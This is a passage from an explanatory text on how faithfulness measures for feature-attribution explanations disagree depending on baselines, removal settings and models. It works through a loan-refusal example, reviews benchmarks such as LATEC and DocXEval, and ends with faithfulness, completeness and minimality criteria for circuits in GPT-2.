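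Suppose another bank's model looks for four warning signs in an applicant's file: late payments, an overdraft, high debt and a recent change of address. Each feature $x_i$ is 1 if the sign is present and 0 if it is absent. The refusal score is

$$s(x)=0.6\max(x_1,x_2)+0.3\,x_3$$

Either late payments or an overdraft adds 0.6 to the score, and having both adds nothing more. High debt adds 0.3, and the change of address has no effect. One applicant has all four signs, so her score is 0.9. The baseline is zero for every feature.

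Attribution A gives the four signs scores of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and attribution B gives them 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0. A wrongly gives the change of address a nonzero score, and B wrongly makes late payments look five times as important as the overdraft, although the model treats the two alike. Both attributions add up to 0.9, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score, so we cannot use additivity to tell them apart.

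The table shows what happens when the bank removes one or two signs, and what each attribution predicts.

| Signs removed | Score left | Actual drop | Drop predicted by A | Drop predicted by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| late payments | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| overdraft | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| debt | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| address | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| late payments, overdraft | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
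| late payments, debt | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| late payments, address | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| overdraft, debt | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| overdraft, address | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| debt, address | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A's top two features are late payments and the overdraft. Removing both lowers the score by 0.6, while keeping only those two gives a score of 0.6, which is 0.3 below the full 0.9, so the sufficiency gap is 0.3. B's top two are late payments and debt. Removing them lowers the score by only 0.3, because the overdraft still adds 0.6, but keeping only those two preserves the full 0.9, so the gap is 0. A is therefore better by comprehensiveness, and B is better by the sufficiency gap.

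Faithfulness correlation compares the predicted drops with the actual ones. It divides the summed products of their deviations from the mean by the square root of the two sums of squared deviations. For the four single removals, this gives

$$\text{A: } \frac{-0.0075}{\sqrt{0.0275\times0.0675}}=-0.17,\qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.0225}{\sqrt{0.1475\times0.0675}}=0.23$$

and for the six pairs it gives

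$$\text{A: } \frac{0.075}{\sqrt{0.055\times0.255}}=0.63,\qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.135}{\sqrt{0.295\times0.255}}=0.49$$

| Measure | Setting | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | top two | 0.6 | 0.3 | A |
| Sufficiency gap (low is good) | top two | 0.3 | 0 | B |
| Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | one removed | −0.17 | 0.23 | B |
| Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | two removed | 0.63 | 0.49 | A |
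| Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | three removed | 1.00 | 0.59 | A |

The three rows for faithfulness correlation use the same formula, model, applicant and explanations. Only the number of features removed at a time differs, yet A's score ranges from worse than chance to perfect. Removing one feature at a time never shows that late payments or the overdraft matter, because either one is enough to keep the model's output the same. Removing two or three at a time includes cases where both are gone. A paper that reports a faithfulness correlation of 0.63 without saying how many features were removed at a time omits the setting that determines which explanation scores higher.

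### When one explanation's scores are ten times larger

Multiplying every score in A by 10 gives the signs scores of 3, 3, 2 and 1. The features keep their order and proportions, and the correlation over pairs is still 0.63. But infidelity, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual drops, rises from 0.07 to 18.8. Lower infidelity is better, and B's infidelity over pairs is 0.09, so the original A does slightly better than B, while the enlarged A has more than 200 times B's infidelity.

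Existing methods produce scores on different scales. Subhash and colleagues note that some give positive and negative scores while others give only non-negative ones, and gradients and Shapley values are in different units. A comparison by infidelity can therefore reflect the methods' units more than their accuracy. Whether the difference in scale is an error depends on how people use the scores. An applicant is misled if she reads that her overdraft added 3 points to a score that cannot exceed 0.9, but the scale doesn't matter to a developer who wants only the order of the features.

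Researchers often normalise attributions to put them on a common scale, but this can change the comparison too. Multiplying A and B by the factors that minimise their infidelity (0.59 for A and 0.54 for B) gives infidelities of 0.031 and 0.033, so most of A's original lead came from the size of its scores. Dividing each attribution's scores by their sum would instead raise both infidelities, because the scores would then add up to 1 while the output still changes by 0.9.

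### Settings that papers leave out

Gipiškis and Kurasova found that papers routinely omit the context readers need to interpret a score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, recommends that researchers report details including the baseline, the output they explain and any processing of the scores, each of which can change a result.

The choice of baseline can reverse how A and B rank on comprehensiveness in the example. Suppose most of the bank's customers have an overdraft, so the bank uses 1 as the baseline for that feature and 0 for the others. Removing A's top two features then has no effect, because the overdraft stays in place, while removing B's top two still lowers the score by 0.3, so B now ranks higher.

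Scores for images also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compared three methods on handwritten digits by removing pixels and measuring the area under the curve of the model's output, where lower is better. When uniform noise replaced the pixels, plain gradients (which the paper calls Saliency) came first with 20.23 and LRP last with 25.19. With blurring instead, LRP came first with 19.31 and gradients scored 22.96. Both replacements are common, as is replacing pixels with zeros, which may have no effect on an image with a black background.

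The number of features affects comprehensiveness as well as correlation. A and B score differently only when the top two features are used. With the top one or the top three, they tie on both comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap.

Pooling several set sizes avoids the choice of one size but can give a good score to an explanation that contains no information about which sign matters. If a researcher pools the removals of one, two and three signs before computing the correlation, A gets 0.78 and B gets 0.68. An explanation that gives all four signs the same score gets 0.64, slightly more than A got for pairs. It does well because larger sets have both larger predicted drops and larger actual drops. When every set has the same size, its correlation is undefined because all its predictions are equal.

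Papers also average the drops differently. The original AOPC counts the unchanged input as a step, while *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) starts with the first removal. For A, the drops after one to four removals are 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, so the original version averages over five steps and gives 0.48, while the other averages over four and gives 0.60.

A score can use signed or absolute values for either the output or the attribution. An absolute change in the output, as in PGI, treats rises and falls alike. Using absolute attributions changes which features the test removes. Subhash and colleagues rank features from the largest score to the smallest, so a feature with a score of −0.4 comes last. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes deletion curves that rank by magnitude, where the same feature might come first. SmoothGrad can average either the gradients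 or their absolute values, and the absolute version does not show whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

Whether the score is a probability or a logit (the raw score behind it) can change which method does better on average over several inputs. Suppose one method's top features lower the refusal probability from 0.99 to 0.90 for one applicant and have no effect on another. A second method's top features have no effect on the first applicant but lower the other applicant's probability from 0.60 to 0.40. The second method looks better when the average drops are measured in probabilities (0.045 and 0.10), but the first looks better when they are measured in logits (1.20 and 0.41). Shanklin and colleagues allow either kind of score in their notation.

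Readers also need to know whether a high or low score is good. In the standard deletion test, a low score is good. Gipiškis and Kurasova's template for documenting measures has no field for this. In their completed example for the deletion test, they warn that a method could cheat by making the model's confidence drop and so get a "high" score, and that a good explanation could get an artificially low one. Both warnings make sense only if a high score is good.

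Wickstrøm and colleagues showed how much freedom these settings give a researcher who wants a particular result. They tried 18 combinations, all based on common practice, varying the number of pixels per step, the replacement and whether to normalise the attributions. On chest X-rays, each of the three methods came first under some settings. On 100 ImageNet photographs, plain gradients came first in every attempt, but their lead over the next method shrank from 3.8 points to less than half a point.

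Their remedy is to rank the methods under every combination of settings and average the ranks. On a scale where 0 is best, LRP averaged 0.29 across all four datasets, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) 0.31 and plain gradients 0.41. The standard deviations ranged from 0.14 to 0.31, so the averages do not establish a clear order. Someone also has to decide which settings to include, and Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a bad choice could make manipulation easier.

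### The same measure on different models

A perfect explanation can get different scores for different models. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with two linear models that each have four features, all equal to 1. The features contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 to the first model's output and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to the second's. The correct attribution's comprehensiveness, averaged over removing one to four features, is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer features.

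Interactions between features have a larger effect. Edin and colleagues built one model in which either of two features is enough to produce an effect and another in which both are necessary. Whatever order the features are removed in, comprehensiveness is at most 0.60 for the first model and at least 0.65 for the second. The worst possible explanation of the second model therefore scores better than the best possible explanation of the first.

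Language models that classify short reviews show similar differences. The highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and mediocre for the second. At least eleven studies at leading conferences and journals compare such scores across models.

Their solution is to rescale each score by its lowest and highest possible values:

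$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Finding the exact limits means trying every order of removal, which is feasible only for short texts, since even ten words can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues keep only the most promising orders at each step. On a set of news articles, rescaling greatly changed how models ranked by comprehensiveness (the rankings before and after had a correlation of only 0.25), but it changed the ranking of explanation methods within a model much less (0.90). Comparing methods on one model is therefore much safer than comparing scores across models, at least for the twelve models they tested in 2024. They did not test whether explanations with high rescaled scores are more useful to people.

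### How the removal itself affects the result

ROAR introduced retraining in 2019 because altered images do not resemble the training data, but sources disagree on how large the problem is. According to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), part of the fall in performance came from this mismatch. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that the mismatch can entirely explain an attribution's apparent faithfulness. Retraining takes a lot of computation because it requires a new model for each method and each share of removed pixels.

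In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) also found that the shape of the removed area can reveal what was in the picture. If an explanation of a bird photograph marks exactly the bird, blacking out those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained model can learn to recognise birds by the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR counts the removed pixels as unimportant. This leakage strongly affected results, and different removal tests ranked the same methods in conflicting orders.

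Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each gap with values interpolated from the surrounding pixels, plus some noise. This makes the outline harder to see. ROAD also skips the retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99 per cent. But *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that the interpolation depends on the properties of images, so ROAD does not suit loan files or text.

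ROAD did not completely remove the effect of shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) took attribution maps and either blurred them or replaced each value with the largest one nearby. Neither step uses the model, so the altered maps contain no new information about it. Yet in most comparisons they scored better on ROAD, meaning that accuracy was lower when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first. A method that produces smooth blobs may therefore score better than one that produces scattered dots for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

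Researchers still use ROAD. *H-Sets* (2026), on interactions between image features, chose it over insertion and deletion because those tests create unnatural images, and over ROAR because retraining takes a lot of computation. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) presents ROAD as a way to reduce some artefacts of removal without eliminating them all. It tested nine methods on satellite images of burn scars and got the same ranking whether it removed the most or the least relevant features first. This supports the claim that ROAD gives consistent rankings, but consistent results can share a bias, such as a preference for certain shapes.

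The two papers also report ROAD in opposite directions. *H-Sets* averages the drop in the model's output, so a higher score is better. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* reports the area under the curve, so a lower score is better when the most relevant features are removed first.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on an ImageNet classifier with 11 baselines, or choices of replacement values. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the baseline. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images that were far from the training data. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion mainly gives high scores to explanations that quickly turn a strange image into a normal one, whatever the baseline, which could make the ranking stable without making it a better measure of the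 explanations.

One study looked for a baseline that removes information without making images unnatural, and found that existing baselines achieved one aim at the expense of the other. Software that fills the removed area with a realistic background does not solve this. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, and an explanation correctly marks the snow, the software replaces the snow with more snow. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the correct explanation gets a bad score.

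Picard and colleagues instead generate, for each model, an image that makes the input to the model's last layer all zeros. This gave a better trade-off in their tests. However, each model then has its own baseline, so scores from different models no longer come from the same test.

Another response is to average over baselines, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does with black, average-coloured and blurred reference images. Averaging keeps any single baseline from determining the result, and stating the three baselines lets other researchers repeat the test. But readers cannot tell from the average alone whether a method won with all three baselines or only one.

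### Methods judged by the measure they optimise

LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of an input, by weighted least squares, and uses its coefficients as the attribution. Infidelity also measures the squared error of linear predictions for altered copies. If a researcher uses the same alterations and weights for both, LIME minimizes almost the same error that infidelity measures, apart from details such as whether LIME also fits a constant term or limits the number of features. A low infidelity for LIME is then like a model's low error on its own training data, so it is unfair to compare it with the infidelity of a method designed to optimize something else.

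In the example of the four warning signs, the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity misdescribes the model. When infidelity is computed over all pairs of removed signs, this attribution gives 0.2 each to late payments, the overdraft and debt, and −0.1 to the change of address, with an infidelity of 0.02. The negative score implies that moving house helped the applicant, although the model ignores it, and the scores add up to 0.5 instead of 0.9. The Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. They treat late payments and the overdraft equally, give the change of address nothing and have the correct sum, but their infidelity is higher, at 0.06.

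If the test removes one sign at a time, the best attribution is 0, 0, 0.3 and 0, with an infidelity of zero. This attribution implies that neither late payments nor the overdraft contributed to the refusal.

Similar advantages exist elsewhere. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods with additivity built in pass a test of additivity trivially. Picard and colleagues show that the baseline alone can favour a family of methods, even for a linear model. Suppose one feature has a weight of 2 and a value of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 5. Setting them to zero changes the output by 2 and 5, so a deletion test favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input, such as integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Shifting both by the same random amount changes the output in proportion to the weights, 2 and 1, which favours plain gradients. (Their formula adds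 noise that is never negative, which would raise the output for positive weights, so the second result requires subtracting the noise.)

A measure can itself be used as an explanation method. Edin and colleagues' search for the highest possible comprehensiveness also finds the order of features that achieves it, and anyone could present that order as an explanation. They cite earlier work arguing that removal tests may therefore measure how similar a method is to the test rather than how faithful it is. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) likewise warns that researchers can optimise explanations for a measure without making them reflect how the model decides.

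Optimising a measure can be reasonable. If a loan officer needs to predict what happens when two warning signs disappear, the attribution with the lowest infidelity over pairs is the best linear guide, even though it gives moving house an odd score. The result becomes misleading when a paper presents it as evidence of faithfulness in general, or compares the method with others designed for a different goal without mentioning the difference.

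## How often do the measures rank explanation methods differently?

Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can reverse one another's rankings, but a single pair of explanations is enough to prove that. Finding out how often it happens takes experiments. Researchers run several explanation methods on the same models, rank the methods by each measure, and correlate the rankings, usually with Spearman's correlation:

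$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of methods and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$. If two measures rank four methods in the same order except that the top two are swapped, the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho$ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Two measures can be fairly highly correlated and still rank many pairs of methods in opposite orders. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, this happens for about 14 per cent of pairs at a correlation of 0.9, about 29 per cent at 0.6, and half at zero.

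People who propose measures seldom check how often the measures rank explanation methods differently. Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys and found that few proposals analyze a measure's sensitivity or stability, and that researchers rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between measures.

### Three causes of a low correlation

Two measures may target different quantities. In the earlier loan model, where either of two features is enough, a rationale that names only one of them has a comprehensiveness of 0, as a useless explanation would, and a sufficiency gap of 0, as a perfect explanation would. More careful measurement would not remove this disagreement.

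Noise can also lower a correlation. Many measures depend on random draws, such as which sets of features to remove, and a second run gives a different score. Psychologists have a standard formula for the effect:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning how well each correlates with itself across repeated measurements. The formula assumes that the two measures' errors are independent. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation is only 0.49, so two measures of nearly the same property would appear to measure different properties.

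The third cause is a difference in settings, such as the baseline or the number of features removed, which can reverse a ranking even when the formula stays the same.

To separate the causes of disagreement, a researcher would repeat each measure with new random draws to estimate the noise, then give all the measures the same settings. Any remaining disagreement would suggest that the measures assess different properties. Most of the studies below do only part of this.

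### Faithfulness measures on documents

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 measures on models that read documents such as forms, receipts and letters. The study applied 13 explanation methods to 32 combinations of four models and eight datasets. Depending on the dataset, the models sorted documents into types, labelled individual words (as part of an address, for example) or found answers to questions. The study ranked the methods by their average scores and correlated the rankings within two categories of measures, faithfulness and complexity.

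| Measures | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|
| AOPC, ABPC, single-feature correlation, faithfulness correlation, "sufficiency" | strong |
| Sensitivity-n with other faithfulness measures | about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity as a rank correlation | weak, and only with single-feature correlation |
| Monotonicity as a pass-or-fail test | none |
| Infidelity | none |
| Entropy, Gini index, share of scores above a threshold | about 0.54 to 0.66 |
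| Effective complexity | very weak with entropy and the Gini index, none with the share |

ABPC is the area between two perturbation curves, one for removing the most relevant features first and one for removing the least relevant first. This study measures "sufficiency" by adding features back from the highest-ranked down and taking the area under the whole curve, so its measure is closer to the insertion curve than to DeYoung and colleagues' formula.

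The strong agreement in the top row is the best recent evidence that a family of faithfulness measures can give stable rankings. Part of this agreement arises because ABPC reuses the curve from AOPC, and all five measures work on the same groups of features and replace them with the same baselines. These shared settings make this a fair test of whether the formulas agree, but the agreement could be weaker between two papers that choose their own baselines.

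Saifullah and colleagues chose their baselines by replacing random features with each candidate, such as a blank embedding or an average image, and keeping the one that changed the model's performance least. They reasoned that a larger change probably came from unnatural inputs. But a baseline that left some of the information in place would also change performance little.

Faithfulness correlation and sensitivity-n each ranked the methods very similarly whether the test removed 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the features. In the example of the four warning signs, however, removing two features instead of one changed which explanation scored best. That example concerned one applicant, whereas these rankings average over many documents, so reversals in opposite directions can cancel out. Even when the ranking of methods is stable, the best-scoring explanation for a single case may therefore depend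 on how many features are removed.

Monotonicity, one of the two measures that correlate with no other, was tested with AIX360, where a single small dip in the output is enough to fail. Most explanations failed, so most methods tied at zero and could barely be ranked. For question answering, the correlation was undefined. The lack of correlation therefore does not show that monotonicity targets a different quantity.

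Infidelity gave 11 of the 13 methods nearly identical scores. The formula is probably not the cause, because Saifullah and colleagues compute sensitivity-n as the same squared error with a different perturbation, and sensitivity-n agrees moderately with the other measures. Sensitivity-n resets a random share of the feature groups. Their version of infidelity resets the whole input to a slightly noisy baseline, so it mainly tests whether the attribution scores add up to the total change in the output. It also uses the raw attribution scores instead of the group totals. Since both settings differ, the experiment cannot show which one matters more. Saifullah and colleagues call infidelity unreliable, but according to a footnote, they tested only the version with a noisy baseline.

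They also tested whether the differences between methods were statistically significant, and on several measures most were not. For example, KernelSHAP ranked above integrated gradients on additivity, but the difference was not significant. When two measures rank such a pair differently, chance may explain the disagreement. These tests compare methods across datasets and models, so they do not show how much a score would change if someone reran the same measure.

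### Measures of uncertainty attributions

An uncertainty attribution scores each feature by how much it contributes to the model's uncertainty. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) computes these scores by running a network many times while randomly switching off neurons or connections, explaining each prediction, and recording how much each feature's score in the explanations varies between runs. It tests the results with eight measures on two datasets, one of wine-quality ratings with 11 features and one of handwritten digits.

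Most of the evidence is about individual measures, not the conflict between measures that the title suggests. Schiller and colleagues use "inter-method reliability" to describe whether two attribution methods score well on the same inputs under a single measure. Most measures had values below 0.5, but these values don't show whether two measures agree.

The study correlated different measures only for "conveyance", the property that uncertainty reliably shows up in the attribution. One measure, relative rank improvement, scores how far a feature rises in the ranking when it is given an extreme value. A move from fourth place to first scores 0.75. The other, uncertainty conveyance similarity, compares the attribution with a mathematical approximation of what it should be. On the wine data, the two measures' scores for individual wines were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.11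 and 0.09.

Yet the average scores on the same data largely agree. Both measures put LRP, integrated gradients and gradient times input ahead of SHAP and LIME, so someone choosing only between these two groups would have reached the same conclusion with either measure. The near-zero correlations concern only whether a wine that scores high on one measure also scores high on the other.

The averages also conflict on the digits. When Schiller and colleagues switched off neurons, LRP came last on relative rank improvement and first on the similarity measure (computed with cosine similarity). They conclude that the two measures capture complementary aspects of conveyance. This is plausible because the measures work so differently, but noise could also explain the conflict. The ranking by relative rank improvement changed so much from one digit to the next that its average correlation was only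 0.025.

The choice of similarity function alone can greatly change a repeatability score. Schiller and colleagues measured repeatability by computing each attribution several times with different random seeds and comparing the results. For SHAP on the wine data, the average similarity was 0.964 by cosine similarity and 0.005 by Spearman's correlation. This is probably because SHAP gave all 11 features nearly equal scores (their entropy was 2.378, and the maximum for 11 features is 2.398). Two lists of nearly equal numbers point in almost the same direction, so their cosine similarity is high even if their order is random. A paper that reported "repeatability" without naming the similarity function could make SHAP look either almost perfectly repeatable or hardly repeatable at all.

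On the wine data, five of the eight measures ranked the explanation methods similarly from one wine to the next, with correlations of 0.76 or more. Relative input stability was the main exception, at 0.136. A few extreme values dominated its average.

### LATEC

The largest of these comparisons covers images and three-dimensional data. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called LATEC with 17 explanation methods and 20 measures: 11 of faithfulness, six of robustness and three of complexity. They computed 378,000 scores on nine datasets. They started from a table of 18 earlier studies, which gave contradictory assessments of some methods, including GradCAM, which highlights the image regions that most affect a network's last layers.

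Klein and colleagues examined how widely a method's ranks spread across the measures of one property. If 11 faithfulness measures all rank a method third or fourth, the spread is small. If its ranks run from 1 to 17, the spread is about as wide as that of random ranks. For each method, they counted the cases in which the spread was significantly smaller than that of random ranks.

For images, the measures agreed in a large majority of cases about KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and a combination of DeepLIFT and SHAP. For occlusion, gradient times input, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT, they agreed in only about 27 per cent of cases. That is still better than chance, since random ranks would pass the test for agreement about 10 per cent of the time. The other 73 per cent were not necessarily random, because a test on three, six or 11 ranks can easily miss moderate agreement.

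The average spread hardly changed between datasets or types of network, so neither seems to be the main source of the disagreement. But the measures differ in both formula and settings, and comparing the ranks cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from each.

LATEC and *DocXEval* also rank different methods first. Expected Gradients, also known as GradientSHAP, was the overall winner in LATEC but was not among the leaders in *DocXEval*, where occlusion came first. The inputs, models and settings all differ, so each result may be right for its own domain.

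### When complexity measures agree

The three complexity measures in LATEC hardly ever disagreed. Klein and colleagues were suspicious of this agreement because the measures rated GradCAM and attention maps as significantly more complex than other explanations, although these maps looked more compact and less noisy. The measures agreed because they share the flaw of treating every pixel separately. They therefore count a solid patch of 500 pixels as more complex than 100 dots scattered over the image, even if a person would find the patch easier to understand.

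*DocXEval* groups pixels into patches and word fragments into words before it computes complexity, which may reduce this problem. In its results, entropy, the Gini index and the share of scores above a threshold agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.66. By the earlier conversion, two of these measures would order between a quarter and a third of all pairs of methods differently.

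The results for effective complexity are harder to reconcile. It was one of the three measures that agreed in LATEC, but in *DocXEval* it had almost no correlation with the others. Saifullah and colleagues expected this because their version runs the model and the other complexity measures do not. Klein and colleagues drew on implementations from Quantus, a software library whose version of effective complexity counts the scores above a threshold without running the model. If they used that version in LATEC, this is another case of two different quantities sharing a name.

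### Graph networks

Steve Azzolin and co-authors studied faithfulness measures for graph neural networks. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Azzolin's group wrote the measures with explicit parameters and recommended choosing the parameters to suit the task. An explanation could be faithful under one measure and unfaithful under another. Explicit parameters help to isolate the effect of each setting, since a researcher can change one and keep the rest fixed.

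Azzolin and co-authors also doubted whether faithfulness was always "a sensible design goal" for these networks. They argued that in some of them, every part of the graph affects the output, so the only perfectly faithful explanation is the whole graph, which is uninformative. Conflicting measures alone would not justify their doubt, since measures of a worthwhile quality can also conflict.

### Earlier tests of the measures themselves

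This way of testing measures owes much to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), which borrowed its approach from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. The network takes the place of the person being tested, each explanation method is a test, the measure scores it, and each image is a different rater. The paper points out that a measure must be reliable to be valid, but may be reliable and still measure the wrong thing.

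To find out whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. If the rankings disagree 70 per cent as much as they would by chance, alpha is 0.3, and the ranking for a new image is hard to predict. They also measured what psychologists call internal consistency by correlating the scores that different measures gave to the same method's explanations.

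The experiment used one network, trained to classify small colour photographs, and four explanation methods. It also included an edge detector as a control, which draws outlines without using the network. It tested AOPC in both orders of removal and the single-feature correlation, replacing pixels with either the average colour or random colours. The study concluded that the measures were unreliable for individual images, were sensitive to details such as the replacement colour, and did not measure the same underlying notion of fidelity.

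The evidence for the last conclusion is weaker, because the experiment did not estimate noise separately. Tomsett and colleagues did not repeat their measurements, reasoning that the network and the explanation methods always give the same result. But their measures vary between runs, because the random colours change and the single-feature correlation uses 100 randomly chosen pixels out of 1,024. These random choices could therefore account for some of the disagreement between the measures. Their test of two replacements was better suited to isolating the effect of a setting.

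Later researchers disagree about how to interpret some of these tests. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) treats it as desirable for images that score high with one explanation method to score high with the others too. Schiller and colleagues argue that a low correlation between these scores need not be a fault in the measure, because methods that work differently may succeed on different inputs. Their argument is convincing, since faithfulness does not require all methods to do poorly on the same images.

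Correlations cannot identify which of two conflicting measures is better. Chan and colleagues tried to do so in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), with a quantity they call diagnosticity:

$$D(F)=\Pr\big(u\succ_F v\ \big|\ u\succ v\big)$$

This is the probability that measure $F$ ranks explanation $u$ above explanation $v$ when $u$ is more faithful. A measure that ranked explanations at random would score 0.5. Since nobody has a list of truly faithful explanations, Chan and colleagues compared explanations from real methods with random ones, assuming that the real ones are almost always more faithful. They proved that the resulting error in the estimated probability is small if that assumption rarely fails.

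*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes comprehensiveness and sufficiency as generally the more effective measures, but adds that both rely on unnatural inputs. Diagnosticity can expose a measure that is too noisy or badly set up to distinguish random explanations from real ones, but it cannot show whether two good measures assess the same property. Suppose two measures always rank LIME and integrated gradients above random scores, but one always puts LIME first and the other always puts integrated gradients first. Both have a diagnosticity of 1, yet they always disagree about which method a user should choose.

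*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) goes beyond using random explanations by editing the model, which gives researchers better grounds for saying which explanation is faithful.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a tool that tests measures without needing correct explanations. It checks whether a measure's results stay nearly the same after a minor disturbance and change after a disruptive one. This addresses noise more directly than correlating two measures does, but a measure could pass both checks and still capture something other than faithfulness.

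### When the explanations disagree

Explanation methods can also disagree with one another, a different problem that Satyapriya Krishna and co-authors called the "disagreement problem" in 2022. One of their tests counts how many top features two explanations share. In the example of the four warning signs, attributions A and B share one of their top two features, late payments. This comparison needs no measure of faithfulness, and it does not show which explanation is better.

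The two kinds of disagreement can occur separately. Every measure might rank method A as more faithful than method B, even if their explanations are very different. Or two methods might produce nearly the same explanations, and small errors in the measures could then reverse the methods' ranking.

*DocXEval* reports conflicting explanations from the three methods that most consistently ranked near the top: occlusion, integrated gradients and raw attention. Saifullah and colleagues applied all three to a model that sorts scanned documents by type using both the text and the page image. Among the most important tenth of the features, image patches made up 18 per cent according to integrated gradients, 59 per cent according to occlusion and 83 per cent according to raw attention. Part of the gap arises because raw attention gives no separate scores for the position of the text. Even so, integrated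 gradients and occlusion would lead a developer to opposite conclusions about whether the model relies mainly on the text or the page image.

Saifullah and colleagues suggest relying on occlusion because it ranked among the best on faithfulness. But occlusion works by removing features, and most of the faithfulness measures remove them in nearly the same way, with the same baselines. Feature ablation also ranked high and is an even closer match. Its scores are the same drops in output that the single-feature correlation compares them with, so its high rank on that measure follows from its design. The strong agreement among the measures therefore does not settle which of the three explanations is right, since the measures may all give higher scores to methods that resemble them.

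## Has the same confusion reached research on language models?

Language model researchers have given "faithfulness" new meanings. Some ask whether a small part of a network, called a circuit, accounts for how the whole network performs a task. Others ask whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer describes how it reached that answer. Papers in both areas report different quantities under this name, and some of these quantities are older measures applied to new objects.

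### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality of circuits

A language model consists of many small components, such as attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another. A circuit is a set of these components, often with the connections between them, that researchers believe is responsible for a task. They test this by ablating the components outside the circuit, which means overwriting their outputs, and checking whether the model can still do the task.

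In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The model is given a sentence that names two people and then repeats the giver's name, and it has to continue with the other name. After "Anna and Tom sat in the park, and Tom passed a ball to", it should write "Anna". Wang and colleagues measure performance by the logit difference, the raw score of the correct name minus that of the other name, which averages 3.56 for the full model.

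Ablation needs a replacement value, just as removing an input feature does. Wang and colleagues consider zero an arbitrary choice because later components may rely on a head's average output. They instead use the head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name appears twice but keeps what the sentences share, such as their grammar.

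Let $F$ be the average logit difference when only the components in brackets keep their own values, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit, $K$ a set of components and $v$ a single component. The three criteria are:

$$\text{faithfulness: } |F(M)-F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

$$\text{completeness: } |F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K\subseteq C$$

$$\text{minimality: for every } v\in C,\ |F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)| \text{ is large for some } K$$

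The circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, so it achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the result by only about 1 per cent of the model's logit difference. The circuit was weakest on completeness, where random choices of $K$ gave small differences but a search for the worst $K$ found differences of up to 3.09.

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and its logit difference is 3 if at least one of them works and 0 otherwise. If the proposed circuit is $C_1$ alone, its faithfulness gap is 0, which looks perfect. But removing $K=C_1$ leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, so it scores 0, while the rest of the model still scores 3. The incompleteness is therefore 3, because the proposed circuit omits $C_2$.

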